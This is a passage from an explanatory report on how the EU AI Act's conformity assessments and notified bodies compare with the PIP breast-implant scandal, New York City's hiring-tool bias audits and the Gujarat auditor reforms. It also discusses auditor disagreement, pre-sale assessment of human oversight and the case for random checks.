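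The AI Act contains parts of the Gujarat design. For some systems built on a company's own general-purpose model, the Commission appears to choose the notified body, but the provider still pays that body directly. The Act has no central fund and no routine back-checks. A notifying authority could add back-checks by having another team re-examine a random fifth of a body's certificates. If the body had wrongly passed three systems, the authority would have about an even chance of picking at least one of them (1 − 0.8³ = 49%).

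### The PIP breast implants

In Europe's best-known failure of a notified body, Germany's TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received the implants.

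TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was using the wrong silicone.

In *Schmitt* (February 2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test medical devices or examine business records. However, if a body had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court also held that notified bodies existed to protect patients, but left the conditions for compensation to national law.

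Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017. The Paris Court of Appeal held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, though the company has maintained that PIP deceived it too. An injured patient's chance of compensation therefore depended partly on the country where she sued, which weakens the argument that liability keeps assessors careful.

EU medical device law now requires much of what the court held in *Schmitt* that the old law did not require. Under the Medical Devices Regulation of 2017, notified bodies must audit manufacturers' quality systems at least once a year. They must also visit unannounced at least once every five years and test a sample of the devices during that visit. A lead auditor generally may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three consecutive years. The Regulation also involves experts from the Commission and other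 countries in examining notified bodies.

The AI Act's own procedure is closer to the old medical rules. Annex VII requires periodic audits but does not state how often, and it does not require unannounced ones. It lets the notified body run further tests during an audit without obliging it to do so. (A notified body that assesses AI in a medical device must still follow the stricter medical rules.)

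A software company could repeat PIP's fraud fairly easily by submitting a carefully trained face-identification model for assessment and then selling a cheaper one under the same name. Annual meetings at the supplier's office would not reveal the swap, but an assessor who visited a stadium where the software was installed and compared its digital fingerprint with that of the certified version would notice within minutes.

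### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 requires outside audits of certain automated tools for hiring and promotion, a kind of system that the AI Act leaves to internal control. The city has enforced the law since July 2023. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), employers may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

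The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex and racial or ethnic group, comparing selection rates as in the 80% test described earlier. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and comply with it, although other discrimination laws still apply.

Few employers published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 reports and 13 notices. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, could identify only about 20 employers in the city that had completed and published an audit. *Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime.

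It is impossible to tell how many of the employers without a public audit broke the law. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies with identical software can therefore have different duties. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions. *Null Compliance* is named for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot conclude that the employer should have had one.

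Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, the usual American rule of thumb. This may reflect which employers choose to publish more than how fair the tools are. An employer that hides a bad audit risks at most $1,500 a day per violation, while publishing it could help someone bring a much larger discrimination claim.

New York City did little to find employers breaking its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's account, summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller. The city agency enforcing the law had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency had not consulted the city's own technology office, and three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's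 hotline never reached the agency.

Enforcement may now improve. The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from November, reports that the agency has more staff, a larger budget and a new analytics division. Algorithmic decision-making is among its priorities. The early studies describe an audit duty that was hardly enforced, so they may be too pessimistic about a law that an authority actively enforces.

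Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) could collect and analyse the reports for *Auditing the Audits* because employers had to publish them. Researchers will find this harder with assessments under the AI Act. Article 31(7) binds notified bodies' staff to professional secrecy, and although the public can look up many certificates in the EU database, a certificate does not show how thoroughly the assessor worked.

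### What auditors can see and whether they agree

New York's auditors often could not examine the tool itself. The law binds employers, most of whom lease their software, and usually neither they nor their auditors have access to the vendor's system and training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

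*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) reports that restricted access is a common obstacle elsewhere too, and that there is disagreement over who counts as a legitimate auditor. The AI Act does better on access because it places the duty to provide it on the provider, which has the data and the model. Under Annex VII, a notified body can examine training and test data where this is relevant and necessary, and must run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It can also demand access to the trained model, including its parameters, but only after other reasonable means have failed.

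An auditor with full access still has to decide what counts as a failure. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) points out that New York's rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so an audit covering 10,000 applicants could omit a group of 199. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) also describes problems with data quality, demographic coverage and the choice of metrics. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino work for a company that sells audit software, but independent researchers have raised similar concerns.

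A related problem arises in the independent yearly audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of large online platforms. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) examines how the variety of sampling methods in these audits affects efforts to standardise them. If one auditor checks a random sample of decisions and another checks only those that users complained about, their error rates are not comparable.

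Some measurements of the disagreement come from medicine. *One note in three* (2026) compares audits of AI scribes, which write up doctors' consultations. Omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in the earlier audits it discusses, but 23% in its own count. The audits covered different products and used different review standards. The paper concludes that a difference in standards alone could produce a gap as large as the one between the published audits.

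Experts can disagree even when they apply the same rules to the same material. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), an AI auditor audited 124 urology consultations and flagged possible problems. Three academic urologists used the same guidelines and transcripts but reached only slight to fair agreement on which flags were meaningful. The AI auditor's measured accuracy therefore depended on which urologist's judgments were treated as correct.

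High agreement can also be misleading. The same paper describes an AI judge that agrees with clinicians on 90% of medical notes. At that rate of agreement, the judge may catch 90% of unsafe notes if they are common, but may miss every one if they are rare. An authority that compares two notified bodies should therefore count the defective systems each one finds, and give little weight to how often their verdicts match.

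Testing laboratories compare their results through proficiency testing, in which several laboratories measure the same sample. Notified bodies could do the same by each assessing a fictitious provider's file that contains known defects. They could organise this through the coordination activities that Article 31(12) obliges them to take part in. Additional harmonised standards would also narrow the differences between assessors, but only where those standards set measurable requirements.

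### Assessing human oversight before anyone uses the system

Human oversight is particularly hard to assess in advance because Article 14(3) lets the provider leave some measures for the deployer to implement. An assessor can test the measures built into the system, but can judge the deployer's measures only from documents, and the deployer may not yet have hired the people who will carry them out.

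| Aspect of oversight | What an assessor can examine before sale | What depends on the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene | Whether an override really changes the outcome; whether the stop function works safely | Whether the overseer has permission to use them |
| Understanding the output | Whether typical users interpret the scores correctly after reading the instructions | Whether the assigned person has learned to do so |
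| Time | How long a careful review takes | How many cases each person gets |
| Two-person verification | Whether the software withholds a match until two people have separately confirmed it | Whether those people can compare faces; whether they share a password |

The evidence in the first column is useful. For example, the Lyon laboratory could ask 20 security workers who have never seen the stadium software to review a set of matches, some of them false. If most of them misread the similarity score in the same way, the screen design is probably at fault, and the supplier can correct it before any stadium buys the product.

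A good result proves less, because reviewers may work under different conditions once the system is in use. Suppose the 20 workers reject 80% of the false matches when they have two minutes for each. Reviewers at a stadium that allows 20 seconds might reject far fewer with the same software. The assessor can check that the instructions state the necessary time, but cannot control the stadium's staffing or predict how attentive the reviewers will be after a year of routine work.

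An assessor should also reject oversight measures that no ordinary customer could carry out. A supplier that tells a stadium to have a forensic examiner confirm every biometric match, for example, has passed the problem to the customer without solving it.

Later audits can fill part of the gap. Jacobs and colleagues explain that a notified body's surveillance of the quality management system also covers how the provider monitors its products after sale, including information from particular deployers. If several stadiums' logs show that reviewers confirm nearly every match within two seconds, the provider should investigate, and the notified body can check whether it did. This works only if stadiums share their logs. Recruitment tools don't get these audits, because internal control involves no notified body at any stage.

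A certificate for the stadium system is therefore evidence that competent people could oversee it under suitable conditions. Only the deployer, or an authority that inspects the deployer, can establish whether they do so in practice.

### Whether to extend outside assessment

Recital 125 of the AI Act explains why most Annex III systems do not need outside assessment. Existing certifiers have experience with product safety, but these systems pose different risks. Lawmakers therefore limited the role of notified bodies "at least in an initial phase", leaving open whether to expand it later.

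The case for extending outside assessment is that a provider has an interest in passing its own product. A recruitment tool can affect far more people than a stadium camera, and the harm is harder to notice. A visitor wrongly detained by police knows that something went wrong, but a rejected applicant rarely learns that the software misread a career break. An outside assessor might catch defects that the provider's staff overlooked or preferred not to find.

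The first argument against outside assessment is its cost. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that verification would cost suppliers €3,000 to €7,500 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Most companies can afford that, but the estimate is old, and every substantial modification would require a new assessment. A small company that often improves its software might delay a useful correction to avoid the fee.

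Experts are also scarce. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, already expects bottlenecks in its own field by August 2028, even without any extension to recruitment. This warning is more credible because its members would profit from more assessments, although they would also benefit from a quick and simple designation process.

Another objection, based on the evidence from Gujarat, PIP and New York, is that a weak outside assessment can be worse than none, because it costs money and gives buyers a false sense of security. An employer that sees a certificate may take less care in choosing its overseer. But better design can help. In Gujarat, false reports fell by about 80% once plants no longer chose and paid their auditors.

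Random checks would be a sensible intermediate step. Suppose providers launch 300 recruitment tools a year and qualified assessors can examine 60. If every tool needed an assessment, assessing the first year's tools would take five years. If a market surveillance authority instead had 60 randomly chosen tools examined at public expense, providers would face a 20% chance that an expert would repeat their self-assessment of any given tool, the same probability as in Gujarat.

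If 30 of the 300 tools had serious defects, the authority would examine only about six of those 30. Most of the benefit would have to come from providers taking more care because their tools might be examined. The Gujarat trial makes this plausible but does not prove it, because its back-checks targeted hired auditors, not companies that assessed themselves. The penalty for a false self-assessment would also have to be large enough to deter providers.

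Such checks suit recruitment better than waiting for complaints. The New York agency relied on complaints to enforce the law, but *Null Compliance* reported no known complaints by the time the study was finished. Applicants had little chance of knowing whether the law covered the tool that had rejected them.
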